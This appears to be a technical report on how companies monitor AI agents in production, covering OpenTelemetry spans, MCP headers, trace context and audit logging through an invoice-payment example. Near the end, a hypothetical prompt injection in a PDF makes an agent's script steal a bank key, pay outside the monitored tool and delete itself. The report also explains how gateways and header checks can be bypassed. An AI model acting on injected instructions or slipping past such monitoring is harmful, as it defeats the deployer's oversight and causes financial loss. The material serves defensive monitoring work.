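# Measuring AI agents in production: what companies can observe and how far it supports a risk model

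## What a deployed agent does and which measurements matter

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, choosing and calling software tools. A tool might search a database, edit a customer record or move money. The company that runs the agent in its business is the deployer, and the company that supplies the model, often a separate one, is the model provider. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of the 20 deployment teams interviewed used closed-source models, with ten teams naming Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT.

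An agent that can change a company's data and spend its money can make mistakes in doing either, so the company wants to know how often mistakes happen and what they cost. It has to work out both from records. Records of tool calls are fairly easy to collect, because agents can call their tools through standard messages that have the same format for every tool. It is much less clear how far such records can support an estimate of risk.

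Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners behind 86 systems in production or pilot use. Finance and banking was among the most common fields, at 44% of the systems that reported one, and 68% of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The survey dates from the second half of 2025 and probably leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and they warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, cites a Deloitte poll in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature governance model for them.

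### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a company runs an accounts-payable agent that handles 20,000 invoices a month. Its four tools let it read invoices, query the ledger, change supplier details and send payments. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes a similar product that doesn't send payments. It watches a mailbox, extracts the data from each PDF, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice for a human supervisor to check.

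A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from request to final result. In this run, a packaging supplier appears to have emailed an invoice for $4,180, and the PDF lists a bank account the company has never paid.

1. The invoice lands in the mailbox and starts the run. The deployer's mail system keeps the message, and the sender has a copy.
2. The agent's software sends the invoice and the company's instructions to the model, which replies with the name of a tool to call. This exchange happens again before every later step. The deployer can save both sides of it. The model provider has its own record of the call, which may include text that the model wrote on the way to its answer and that the deployer never receives.
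3. The agent calls the invoice reader and gets back a supplier name, an amount and an account number. If the reader is an outside service, the deployer sees what went in and what came out. The tool's owner holds the record of what happened in between.
4. The agent queries the ledger and finds the supplier, a matching order and a different bank account. The deployer runs the ledger, so it holds this record itself.
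5. The agent changes the supplier's bank details to match the invoice. The ledger's change log gains an entry with the old value, the new value, the time and the login that the agent uses.
6. The agent sends the payment. The deployer has the instruction and the bank's acknowledgement, while the bank holds the record of where the money went.
7. The agent writes a closing note, which the deployer stores, and the run ends.

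This is a good run if the supplier really has changed banks, but if somebody forged the invoice, the company has paid a thief. The deployer's records of the seven steps could look exactly the same in both cases. The supplier, an outside party, knows whether it changed banks, and may phone some weeks later to ask about the money if the payment never arrived.

When the agent in Microsoft's product creates a new supplier, the entry stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Microsoft says that companies usually approve suppliers and their bank accounts by calling the supplier's finance department, and that audits require this in many places. The call stops some fraud and also produces evidence that the company could not get from any internal log.

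The agent may also handle the same invoice differently tomorrow, for example by querying the ledger twice or stopping to ask for help. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, say the main difference from ordinary software is that identical inputs often lead to different outcomes by different routes. Engineers therefore can't rely on reading the code or rerunning the task to learn what happened in a run, and need a record made at the time.

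### Telemetry, monitoring and observability

Telemetry is the data that software emits about its own operation. Its vocabulary comes from ordinary web services, and the standard definitions are in the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for naming, collecting and sending telemetry. A log is a timestamped message. A span records one operation, with its name, start, end and any details the programmer attached. A trace is the tree of spans that belong to one request.

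The run above would produce a small tree of ten spans, with one span for the whole run and, under it, one for each of the five model calls and four tool calls. At 20,000 invoices a month, that comes to about 200,000 spans, which is too many for people to read, though software can count them easily.

Calls are even easier to count when they all have the same layout. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for the messages agents use to call tools and data sources. The tool's name is always in the same field, so a deployer can count payments or changes of bank details without writing special code for each tool.

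A deployer can use the data for monitoring or for observability, which are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on running large services, defines monitoring as collecting and displaying real-time quantitative data, such as error counts and processing times. It recommends four numbers above all: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail and how close the system is to capacity. Someone chooses the numbers in advance and watches them, and all four would look normal on the day of the forged invoice.

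In its chapter, Google counts a request that returns a success code with the wrong content as an error, but acknowledges that only an end-to-end test can detect it. OpenTelemetry gives a similar example of a shopping site that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put the right shoes in the basket.

Observability is the ability to work out what happened inside a system from the data it emits, even when nobody foresaw the problem. Suppose the supplier does phone, and a finance manager then asks which payments in the past six months went to an account that the agent had entered the same day. Nobody built a dashboard for that question, but an analyst can answer it in a few minutes if the spans include the details of each tool call. If the spans hold only tool names and durations, the analyst has to piece the answer together from the ledger and the bank's records, or can't answer at all.

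Different staff also need different parts of the record. In Moshkovich and Zeltyn's account, developers need structured traces, and testers need the intermediate decisions, such as which tool the agent picked. Reliability engineers look for gradual trends in delay, cost and tool use. Business managers want to compare cost with quality and revenue, which they can't do from a trace alone.

### What the deployer has to find out

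A deployer has to establish five things, listed roughly from easiest to hardest: what the agent did, under whose authority, why, how often it fails and what a failure costs.

A good trace can show most of what an agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability one of its principles, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions afterwards. It recommends that developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. Deployers should configure the logging for their own setting, protect the logs against tampering and set alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them should keep the audit trail coherent.

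The ledger's log ties the new bank details to the agent's login, but it doesn't show who authorized the agent to change them or whether that authorization covered this supplier. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes this gap to the design of enterprise audit logs, which record single events and have no natural place for a grant of authority that lasts beyond any one event.

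There is usually some text that gives a reason for an agent's action. Microsoft's agent puts a tip beside each field that needs review, with a reason for the value it suggests. The Singapore document recommends that developers also log reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer, including the plans it rejected. Such text helps a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer needs separate evidence to tell whether it matches the process that produced the action.

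To learn how often the agent fails, the deployer needs to count its runs, which is easy, and judge each one, which takes work. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation, and that 75% of teams went without formal benchmarks. Spending two minutes checking each of the invoice agent's runs would take about 670 hours a month, or roughly four full-time employees, which would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. So the company will check a sample. Many companies seem to fall short of even this. In a survey of 27 AI product companies in *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had low confidence that model updates actually improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. The survey is small, but companies that specialize in AI products are presumably better at evaluating them than most.

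Insurers have the most practice at measuring the cost of failure. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for actuaries, starts from exposure, the basic unit of risk. In home insurance, one exposure is one house for one year. Frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of exposures, and severity is the average cost of a claim. In the book's example, 100,000 claims on 2,000,000 exposures give a frequency of 5%. With a severity of $3,000, the average loss is $150 per exposure.

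The same arithmetic works for invoices. Say ten of the month's 20,000 payments go wrong and cost $20,000 in total. Frequency is 0.05%, severity is $2,000, and the average loss is $1 per invoice. Using invoices as the only exposure unit can hide a dangerous action, though. Suppose nine of the ten were overpayments costing $500 each, and the tenth was a $15,500 payment diverted after a change of bank details. If the agent makes 100 such changes a month, the average loss is $155 per change, against less than 25 cents per invoice for everything else. One bad event in one month is far too little to base a rate on.

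Here the deployer can measure exposure from protocol messages by counting payments and changes of bank details separately. It can't measure frequency from them, because that depends on somebody finding out that a payment was wrong. Data on severity has to come from the ledger, the bank and the supplier.

### What NIST found about the state of practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) is the broadest review of how organisations monitor AI systems in use. NIST, the US standards agency, combined a literature review with three practitioner workshops. The team drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, then held the workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the appendix that lists them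 gives the total as over 250. The literature review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme.

They use "monitoring" to mean any measurement after deployment, including observability. Their six categories are listed below, each with an example for the invoice agent.

| Category | What it asks | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of invoices paid correctly before and after a model update |
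| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed tool calls, run times, missing spans |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is the output good? | How often reviewers correct the agent's work |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Payments that follow instructions hidden in a PDF |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Payments above the limit without a second approval |
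| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Late payment of small suppliers across many companies |

Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still "nascent". Several of the participants' complaints closely fit the invoice agent. Participants had trouble with logging across distributed infrastructure. They also lacked reliable ground truth, meaning correct answers to compare outputs with. According to the literature, such answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never come. Developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information. One participant said it was often unclear what to monitor and how.

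Rao and colleagues list the problems that practitioners and researchers raised. They did not measure how many companies have each problem or test any monitoring method. Operational and compliance monitoring drew fewer comments than the other categories, which could mean that those problems are smaller or that fewer participants worked on them. The material dates from the first half of 2025, when far fewer companies had agents that could spend money.

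NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop found that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss unauthorised actions by agents, and that investigators struggle to reproduce an incident because the same conditions can produce different outputs. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revisit its guidance on log management and may do separate work on common concepts for tracing what AI systems do.

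## What MCP and OpenTelemetry record about an agent's actions

While NIST considers common concepts for tracing AI systems, engineers already use two open standards that partly serve this purpose. OpenTelemetry publishes naming rules, called semantic conventions, for the spans that describe an agent's work. MCP defines the format of the messages between an agent and its tools. A company that adopts both can count its agent's tool calls with fairly little effort. Joining those calls into complete runs takes more work, and the company can't use either standard to determine whether the agent should have made a payment.

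### The spans that describe a run

Two programs can both send valid OpenTelemetry data but use different names for the same thing. If one agent's software stores the model's name under "model" and another's stores it under "llm", anyone computing a total for both agents has to know both names. An OpenTelemetry working group started on common names for model calls in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by the database vendor Greptime. The group has since added names for agents, tool calls and MCP messages.

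The top span of a run is the agent invocation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires this span to include the operation name and the model provider's name, and calls for the agent's name, ID and version where the software has them. If the company rewrites the invoice agent's instructions in June, it will need the version on each run to compare error rates before and after the change.

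Each model call has its own span under the top span. The main fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* are the model requested, the model that produced the response, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped generating text. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that models process and providers usually charge for. The two model names can differ. In Greptime's example, a program requests "gpt-4o" and gets a response from "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". A deployer that keeps the second name can find the day the provider switched versions and check whether mistakes became more common afterward.

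The instrumentation, the code that creates the spans, may record the wrong provider name because several companies offer models through the same OpenAI-style interface. Under the conventions, instrumentation should omit a token count that it can't obtain efficiently, so a missing count doesn't mean zero. Since version 1.41, the conventions have included a field for the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning, but this field doesn't contain the reasoning text.

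Each tool call gets its own span, whose name includes the tool's name. For tools that the agent reaches through MCP, the conventions define one span that the agent's software creates and another that the tool's server creates. If the agent's software already has a span for the call, the MCP instrumentation should add its fields to that span rather than create a second one, which would make the company count the call twice.

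| Span | Included by default, where available | Included only if the company opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent invocation | Agent name, ID and version; conversation ID; type of error | Instructions and messages |
| Model call | Model requested and model that answered; tokens in and out; reason for stopping | Instructions, messages in and out, list of available tools |
| Tool call | Tool name, start, end, type of error | Arguments and result |

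The right-hand column contains most of what an investigator would want. OpenTelemetry leaves it out by default because messages are likely to contain personal data, according to its documentation. With the default settings, the company's spans for the forged invoice would show that the agent changed a supplier's details and then sent a payment, but not which supplier, which account or how much. Where to keep the content, and for how long, is a separate decision.

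In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) points out that these spans exist only if the agent's framework or added instrumentation creates them. Installing OpenTelemetry alone is not enough, so an agent that a department built for itself may have none.

### Counting tool calls at a gateway

The other place to count calls is at a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and passes calls along. An MCP call to a remote server is an ordinary web request, with labelled lines called headers at the top and a body underneath. In earlier versions of MCP, the tool's name appeared only in the body, so a gateway had to parse every message to find it. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026), written for the industry body Agentic AI Foundation, reports that most web firewalls couldn't do this and that companies mostly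 let MCP traffic through without any rules.

The version of 28 July 2026 changed this. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the specification that covers remote servers, requires the client, meaning the agent's side of the connection, to copy certain fields from the body into headers. Every request needs an Mcp-Method header, and a tool call also needs an Mcp-Name header with the name of the tool. Here is the payment from the invoice run, slightly shortened and with invented IDs:

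```
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_payment

{
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "PK-20931",
      "amount_cents": 418000
    },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-4f1c9a7e2b6d4c0f8a3e5d7b9c1f2e60-b7a4d2e913c85f06-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The gateway counts a payment whenever a request arrives with tools/call and send_payment in its headers. It doesn't have to parse the request body, which contains the invoice and the amount, but it must decrypt the connection because the encryption covers headers too. The company can set limits the same way. Körbächer gives the example of limiting each customer to ten database queries a minute, which a gateway can now enforce with a counter on two headers.

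Such a count would be unreliable if a client could put query_ledger in the header and send_payment in the body. The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and, if they differ, to reject the request with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020.

This protection covers only requests in the new format. The database company pgEdge documents that its MCP server checks the headers on new-format requests but not on older ones. A client that uses an older version can therefore get past a gateway's rules with unchecked headers. The specification recommends that a gateway that enforces rules first check the version header and reject requests where it is old or missing. Körbächer also allows for sending older traffic down a separate path where the gateway parses the body. This seems more practical for a company whose departments upgrade at different speeds.

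Headers can also show how much money is moving. A tool's author may mark individual arguments for copying into headers, and clients then have to copy them. If the payment tool's author marks the amount, the gateway receives 418000 in a separate header and can total the dollars as well as count the payments. The amount has to be in cents, because the specification allows whole numbers, text and true-or-false values but not decimals. Bank account numbers should stay in the body, since every program on the route can read the headers, and the specification advises against marking personal data or secrets. With the amounts in headers, the company can give a risk model its dollar exposure by tool and by day without storing any message content.

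The gateway's raw counts need some correction because one payment can take two calls. Suppose the payment server asks a person to confirm payments above a certain size. Under the July version, the server answers the first call with a request for input, and the client then resends the whole call with the person's reply. If 1,500 of the month's 20,000 payments need confirmation, the gateway counts 21,500 calls. The field that distinguishes an interim response from a final one is in the response body, so the company either reads response bodies or accepts a count that is too high.

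Broken connections also inflate the count. If the connection drops before the server's answer arrives, the client has to send the call again under a new request ID. If the first payment had already gone out, the second call could pay the supplier again unless the payment server recognises the invoice. The headers don't show whether a repeated call was harmless or led to a double payment.

A smaller problem is that tool names can clash. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), another part of the same specification, calls for names to be unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search". The names that servers give themselves may also clash, so the company should count by network address and tool name together.

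Some calls have no HTTP headers because the tool server runs as a local program on the agent's machine and exchanges messages with the agent directly. The August roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) states that each feature built on HTTP either needs a second design for local servers or doesn't work on them, and it includes a plan to move local and HTTP servers onto one format.

### One payment with trace context and without it

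A gateway that reads only headers can count 100 changes of bank details and 20,000 payments in a month, but not how many of those payments came straight after a change of bank details in the same run. A fraud investigator would ask for that number first, and to get it the company has to know which calls belong to the same run.

The standard way to join them is trace context, a set of identifiers that one program passes to the next along with a request. In the payment above, it is the long string called traceparent, which has four parts: a version number, the ID of the whole trace, the ID of the span that made the call, and a flag showing that the caller is recording. The payment server reads the string, gives its own span the same trace ID and records the caller's span as the parent. Software that collects spans from both programs can then assemble them into one tree.

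SEP-414, a Specification Enhancement Proposal for MCP, standardized the name and position of this string. Some MCP software already passed trace context this way, but the specification didn't define where it belonged. One library could have called the field "traceparent" while another added the project's own prefix, as MCP's general naming rule would suggest. Neither library would then have recognized the other's field, and the traces would have been split. The proposal exempts traceparent and two related fields from the prefix rule.

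The run produces 14 spans if the company operates all four of the invoice agent's tool servers, each server creates spans, and every component passes trace context along. Ten of the spans come from the agent's software and four from the servers.

```
Trace 4f1c9a7e...                             Created by

invoke_agent accounts-payable                 agent software
├─ chat example-model                         agent software
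├─ tools/call read_invoice                    agent software
│  └─ tools/call read_invoice                 invoice server
├─ chat example-model                         agent software
├─ tools/call query_ledger                    agent software
│  └─ tools/call query_ledger                 ledger server
├─ chat example-model                         agent software
├─ tools/call update_supplier                 agent software
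│  └─ tools/call update_supplier              supplier server
├─ chat example-model                         agent software
├─ tools/call send_payment                    agent software
│  └─ tools/call send_payment                 payment server
└─ chat example-model                         agent software
```

If the payment server also traces its request to the bank, that span appears one level further down the tree. Suppose the real supplier phones about its missing $4,180. The analyst finds the payment in the payment server's spans and uses the trace ID to find the run. The tree shows that the agent changed the supplier's details two steps before it paid.

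Without trace context, the payment server has no way to tell that its work belongs to a larger run, so it starts a new trace. The agent and the payment server leave these two records:

```
Trace 4f1c9a7e...   10 spans, all from the agent software

invoke_agent accounts-payable
├─ chat example-model
├─ tools/call read_invoice
├─ chat example-model
├─ tools/call query_ledger
├─ chat example-model
├─ tools/call update_supplier
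├─ chat example-model
├─ tools/call send_payment           10:42:07.310 to 10:42:08.905
└─ chat example-model

Trace 91d03b5c...   1 span, from the payment server

tools/call send_payment              10:42:07.352 to 10:42:08.871
```

The other three servers also start their own traces, so one invoice produces five. The agent's trace still has the calls in the right order, and the company can use it to count payments that follow a change of bank details, but it is no longer linked to the servers' records. An analyst who starts from a payment has to find the matching run by comparing tool names and times. If 20,000 invoices are spread over a month's working hours, the agent makes about two payments a minute, and the times will usually identify the right run. If the company pays everything in one nightly batch with dozens of runs in parallel, many payments will overlap, and small differences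 between the machines' clocks could produce false matches. The request ID may not help, because in the specification's examples it is a small number such as 1 or 2, which many requests could share. An invoice number would work if both sides had stored the calls' arguments, but they don't store them by default.

This problem occurs between agents in a system IBM researchers built for IT operations. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that turn an engineer's request into queries, charts and recommendations. One agent receives the request and hands parts of it to the others through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. Five of the six record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry, and each writes its own log.

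In one example from Siddharth and colleagues, an engineer asks for an analysis of cloud costs, and the request passes through all six agents. To follow it, someone has to join all six agents' logs. They write that passing trace context over A2A "would make this direct". Their product helps engineers observe other systems, and the paper dates from November 2026, so neither lack of expertise nor old software explains why the trace context is missing. SEP-414 doesn't solve the problem, because it applies to MCP messages and these agents communicate over A2A.

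Even within MCP, passing trace context is optional. SEP-414 specifies where the string goes if a program sends one, but a program that sends none still complies. One package in Docker's agent, documented on pkg.go.dev (2026) in June, passes trace context in the MCP field and follows the OpenTelemetry names. A deployer has to check each server it uses, and the quickest way is to make a test call that should produce one tree and see whether it does.

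### What the July release removed

The July version of MCP, which standardised trace context, also removed an older way of grouping calls. Previously, a server could open a session and give the client a session ID, which the client attached to each later request. OpenTelemetry's *MCP*, a register of field names, includes this ID, and Greptime's guide lists two measurements of how long sessions last. Model Context Protocol's list of changes for the July version records the removal of both the session and the ID. They were removed so that any copy of a server can handle any request, which lets companies spread traffic over many machines.

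Losing sessions matters less for measurement than it might seem. SEP-2567, the Model Context Protocol proposal to remove them, explains that clients used them in incompatible ways. Some opened a new session for every tool call, which would split the invoice run into four. Others kept one session for every conversation from the application's start until it closed, which could put a whole day's invoices together. ChatGPT had already stopped returning the session ID on tool calls before the release, as a developer complained on OpenAI's forum in *ChatGPT does NOT echo back mcp-session-id anymore*. The reply confirmed that the change was deliberate and wouldn't be reversed. Anyone counting ChatGPT's sessions as tasks would have seen the count change for reasons unrelated to the tasks.

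A company that grouped calls by session now needs another identifier. The trace ID is the obvious choice where every program passes it along, and the OpenTelemetry conventions also include a conversation ID. The company could also give every tool an argument for the invoice number and mark it for copying into a header, so that a gateway can group calls by invoice without parsing the body. However, the model fills in the arguments and may copy a number wrongly. In *Governance as Infrastructure*, Nwodo and Garg (2026) warn against treating the end of sessions as a purely technical matter, because companies also have to revisit permissions and audit.

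The July version also deprecates MCP's own logging feature, which means that the feature will still work for at least a year but new software shouldn't adopt it. The feature lets a server send log messages to the client while working on a request, so the ledger server can send the invoice agent's software a message about what the server is doing. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends OpenTelemetry as the replacement for structured records.

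OpenTelemetry is the better tool, and a company that runs the server itself loses nothing by switching to it. When another company runs the server, the deployer no longer receives the data automatically. Log messages used to reach the client over the same connection as the tool's result, but OpenTelemetry data goes wherever the server's owner sends it, normally to the owner's own storage. The deployer would have to ask for a copy.

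### Self-reported names and tool labels

Suppose a company has three agents that can all send payments, and it wants a separate count for each. MCP messages have a field for the client's name and version, which the July version of MCP moved into every request. But MCP only recommends including the field, and the client fills it in, so a test script copied from the invoice agent may still use that agent's name. The count is good enough for a dashboard. For anything that depends on knowing who acted, the company needs the login behind the request, which raises further questions about agent identity.

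Labels on tools have the same weakness. A server can attach four labels, called annotations, to each tool it offers:

| Annotation | What it describes | Assumed if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to adding something | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | No |
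| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | Yes |

The server's author writes these labels and nothing in the protocol checks them, so exposure estimates based on them, such as a count of calls to tools labelled destructive, may be wrong. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, give the example of a server that labels a tool read-only although the tool deletes files. They add that many servers have no labels and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. The July specification keeps the rule that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

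Labels written in good faith can also mislead a risk model. A payment adds an entry to the accounts and overwrites nothing, so a careful author could label send_payment as not destructive. Correcting a typo in a supplier's address overwrites the old address, so it arguably counts as destructive. A model that ranked tools by this label would rate the address correction as riskier than the $4,180 payment.

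The danger of a tool also depends on which other tools the agent has, and labels on single tools can't show this. Hungerford and colleagues borrow an argument from the programmer Simon Willison, who warns about agents that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send information out. An attacker who controls one email or web page can use such an agent to steal data, even if each tool is harmless alone. Similarly, the invoice agent could safely read a stranger's PDF if it could do nothing else, and could safely change bank details when the instruction comes from the finance department. The forged invoice works because the same agent can read the PDF, change the bank details and then pay.

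A working group on annotations is considering six proposals for changes, according to its charter on the Model Context Protocol site. A deployer can rank its tools by possible loss without waiting for these changes. The invoice agent has four tools, which someone in the finance department could rank in ten minutes. With hundreds of tools from outside servers, ranking them would take much longer, and the company might then use the labels to decide which tools to look at first.

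### Successful calls and wrong payments

An error rate is the easiest number to get from these records, but it is easy to misread. MCP reports errors in two ways. If the request is faulty, such as when it names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool fails, such as when a bank refuses a payment, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true in the response body. A gateway that reads only headers and status codes can therefore count a refused payment as a success, which makes its error rate too low even as a measure of technical failures.

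Reading the body fixes that, but not the larger problem, which is that recorded errors don't show whether a run caused a loss. In the run with the forged invoice, the company loses money even though no tool fails and all 14 spans end without an error. A second run might record an error when the ledger rejects a badly formatted date, but cause no loss because the agent then corrects the date and pays the right supplier.

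The conventions do include an evaluation event, which can hold a score, a label such as "relevant" and an explanation, and can refer back to the model response being evaluated. Wang stresses that OpenTelemetry only stores the evaluation, which a person, a rule or another model has to produce. When the supplier phones three weeks later, the company could attach the label "paid wrong account" to the run. After a year of consistent labelling, it could count known wrong payments by agent version or by model, but it would still miss any that nobody reported.

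### Changing field names

The MCP headers belong to a finished specification, but the OpenTelemetry conventions for AI, which define the span fields, are still in draft and marked "Development" on the project's pages. OpenTelemetry (2026) opened a separate repository for the conventions on 5 May, and the old address now has only a short notice (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). When Wang checked the new repository on 21 August 2026, the conventions were still labelled "Development" and had no official release.

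Some websites report the specification's status incorrectly. Business Tech Navigator, for example, said in June that the working group had released a stable specification in that same repository. A buyer who relied on this might write "complies with the OpenTelemetry standard for AI agents" into a contract, then find that the phrase doesn't refer to any fixed set of fields.

Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed the field for the model provider and replaced the way programs record messages. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, the project told instrumentation developers to keep sending the old names by default and to offer the new ones through a setting. Two agents in the same company can therefore send different names for the same fact, and a query that uses only one name will miss the other agent without warning. If a team upgrades a library, model calls might appear to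 fall when they haven't.

Greptime calls building on the conventions a "reasonable bet" because the main concepts have settled, even if the names haven't. Both Greptime and TrueFoundry sell products that benefit from wider use of the conventions, but the advice seems sound for anyone who keeps track of versions. A company that plans to compare error rates across a year should store the conventions' version with its data, along with a list matching old names to new ones.

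### Plans for an audit trail in MCP

Engineers use traces to find faults, but an audit trail has to satisfy someone who doesn't trust the engineers, so it should be complete and hard to alter. MCP doesn't define an audit trail, although it looked as though it might in March 2026, when its roadmap put audit trails first in a list of problems that large companies were having with the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). WorkOS, a vendor of login software for businesses, took this to mean a record of what the client requested, what the server executed and the result.

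The March roadmap made no firm commitment on business needs. It described them as the least defined of its four priorities, with no working group yet and most of the results expected to be optional extensions to the protocol.

By August, the plan no longer mentioned audit trails. They appear in none of the five new priorities that the lead maintainer introduced in *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026), though one priority covers agent identity and security for businesses, including how an agent can act for a user who isn't present. According to the full post on the Model Context Protocol blog, which reviewed the old priorities, work on business needs had concentrated on security and had mostly improved authorisation, such as by adding stricter checks on who issued a login. The roadmap page, updated on 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026), doesn't mention audit trails either, and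 it postpones the next version of the specification from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

The maintainers allow for work outside the roadmap, so an audit extension could still appear. The identity work may also supply part of what an auditor needs, since a payment record is more useful when it reliably shows whose authority the agent was using. For at least the next few months, a company that needs an audit trail has to assemble it from traces, gateway records and its own system logs, and decide what counts as complete.

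## Choosing where to record and checking what is missing

The records for such an audit trail can come from three places. The agent's software creates traces, a gateway logs the calls that pass through it, and the operating system of the agent's machine can log programs, files and network connections. Each misses actions that another would catch. A company whose agent only calls a few remote tools can do well with traces and gateway logs. Once the agent can run scripts, the company needs operating-system records too.

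| | Agent's code | Gateway | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures | Model calls, tool calls, retries | Tool calls that pass through it | Programs started, files opened, connections made |
| Misses | Whatever a script does after it starts; agents that nobody instrumented | Local tools, direct connections, the effects of a call | Work on other machines; the reason for an action |
| Costs | Developers' time, again whenever the framework changes | One more service to run; milliseconds per call | A few per cent of running time; specialist staff |
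| Controlled by | The team that builds the agent | Usually a platform or security team | Whoever administers the machine |

The agent's code produces the most readable record, but the same code also does the work being recorded. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 365 records from five coding agents with a second log kept outside the agents' software. It found 33 records that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent, which accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had gaps of this kind. The rejected calls never ran, so a count of completed actions would still be right, but an investigator checking what the model had attempted would see no sign that anything was missing.

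A gateway runs separately from the agent, so a faulty agent can't edit the gateway's log. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven MCP gateways and finds that some show the agent one flat list of every tool on every server, while the others group tools by server and give the agent tools for finding the ones it needs. The gateway in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) logs each search for a tool, with the number of results, the servers that matched and the delay. Searches that find nothing are worth watching, because an agent that can't find a payment tool may look for another way to pay.

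Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Agents* that checking each tool call and writing a tamper-evident record before the call ran added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds. At that rate, the invoice agent's 80,000 tool calls a month would take about 11 minutes longer in total.

Agents can bypass a gateway in at least two ways. Calls to local tool servers never cross the network, so a network gateway can't record them. An agent can also connect directly to an outside server unless the company's firewall blocks it. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026, and many MCP servers don't require a login.

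Operating-system records are harder to avoid, because every program on a machine has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or make a connection. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares several recorders for Linux. The oldest, auditd, dates from 2004 and uses the kernel's own audit system. LTTng loads a separate module into the kernel, a mature method with weaker safeguards against faults. Newer tools use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they will finish and stay within their own memory. All of these recorders produce many events but don't show why the agent caused them.

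### One tool call and nine actions

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a fifth tool, run_script, so that it can convert unusual file formats. One day it processes a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The gateway and the operating system leave these records of the same call:

```
Gateway

tools/call run_script      success      3.2 s

Operating system, during the same 3.2 seconds

start      python3 convert.py
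read       /invoices/PK-20931.pdf
write      /invoices/PK-20931.csv
read       /finance/suppliers.csv
read       /home/agent/bank_key
start      curl
connect    203.0.113.40, port 443
connect    the bank's payment service, port 443
delete     convert.py
```

The first three actions perform the conversion the company wanted. The script then reads the supplier list and the bank account key, connects to an unknown address and then to the bank, and deletes itself. If the connection to the bank carried a payment, money left the company without any call to send_payment, and the gateway's count of payments is too low. A risk model that used that count as its exposure would then omit a particularly dangerous payment.

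The operating system's record isn't enough by itself either. A legitimate script might also read the supplier list and contact the bank, and encryption hides the data exchanged over the connections. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent misled by a malicious web page. One monitor records a successful "execute script" call and another records a shell writing to a file, but neither record is enough to identify an attack.

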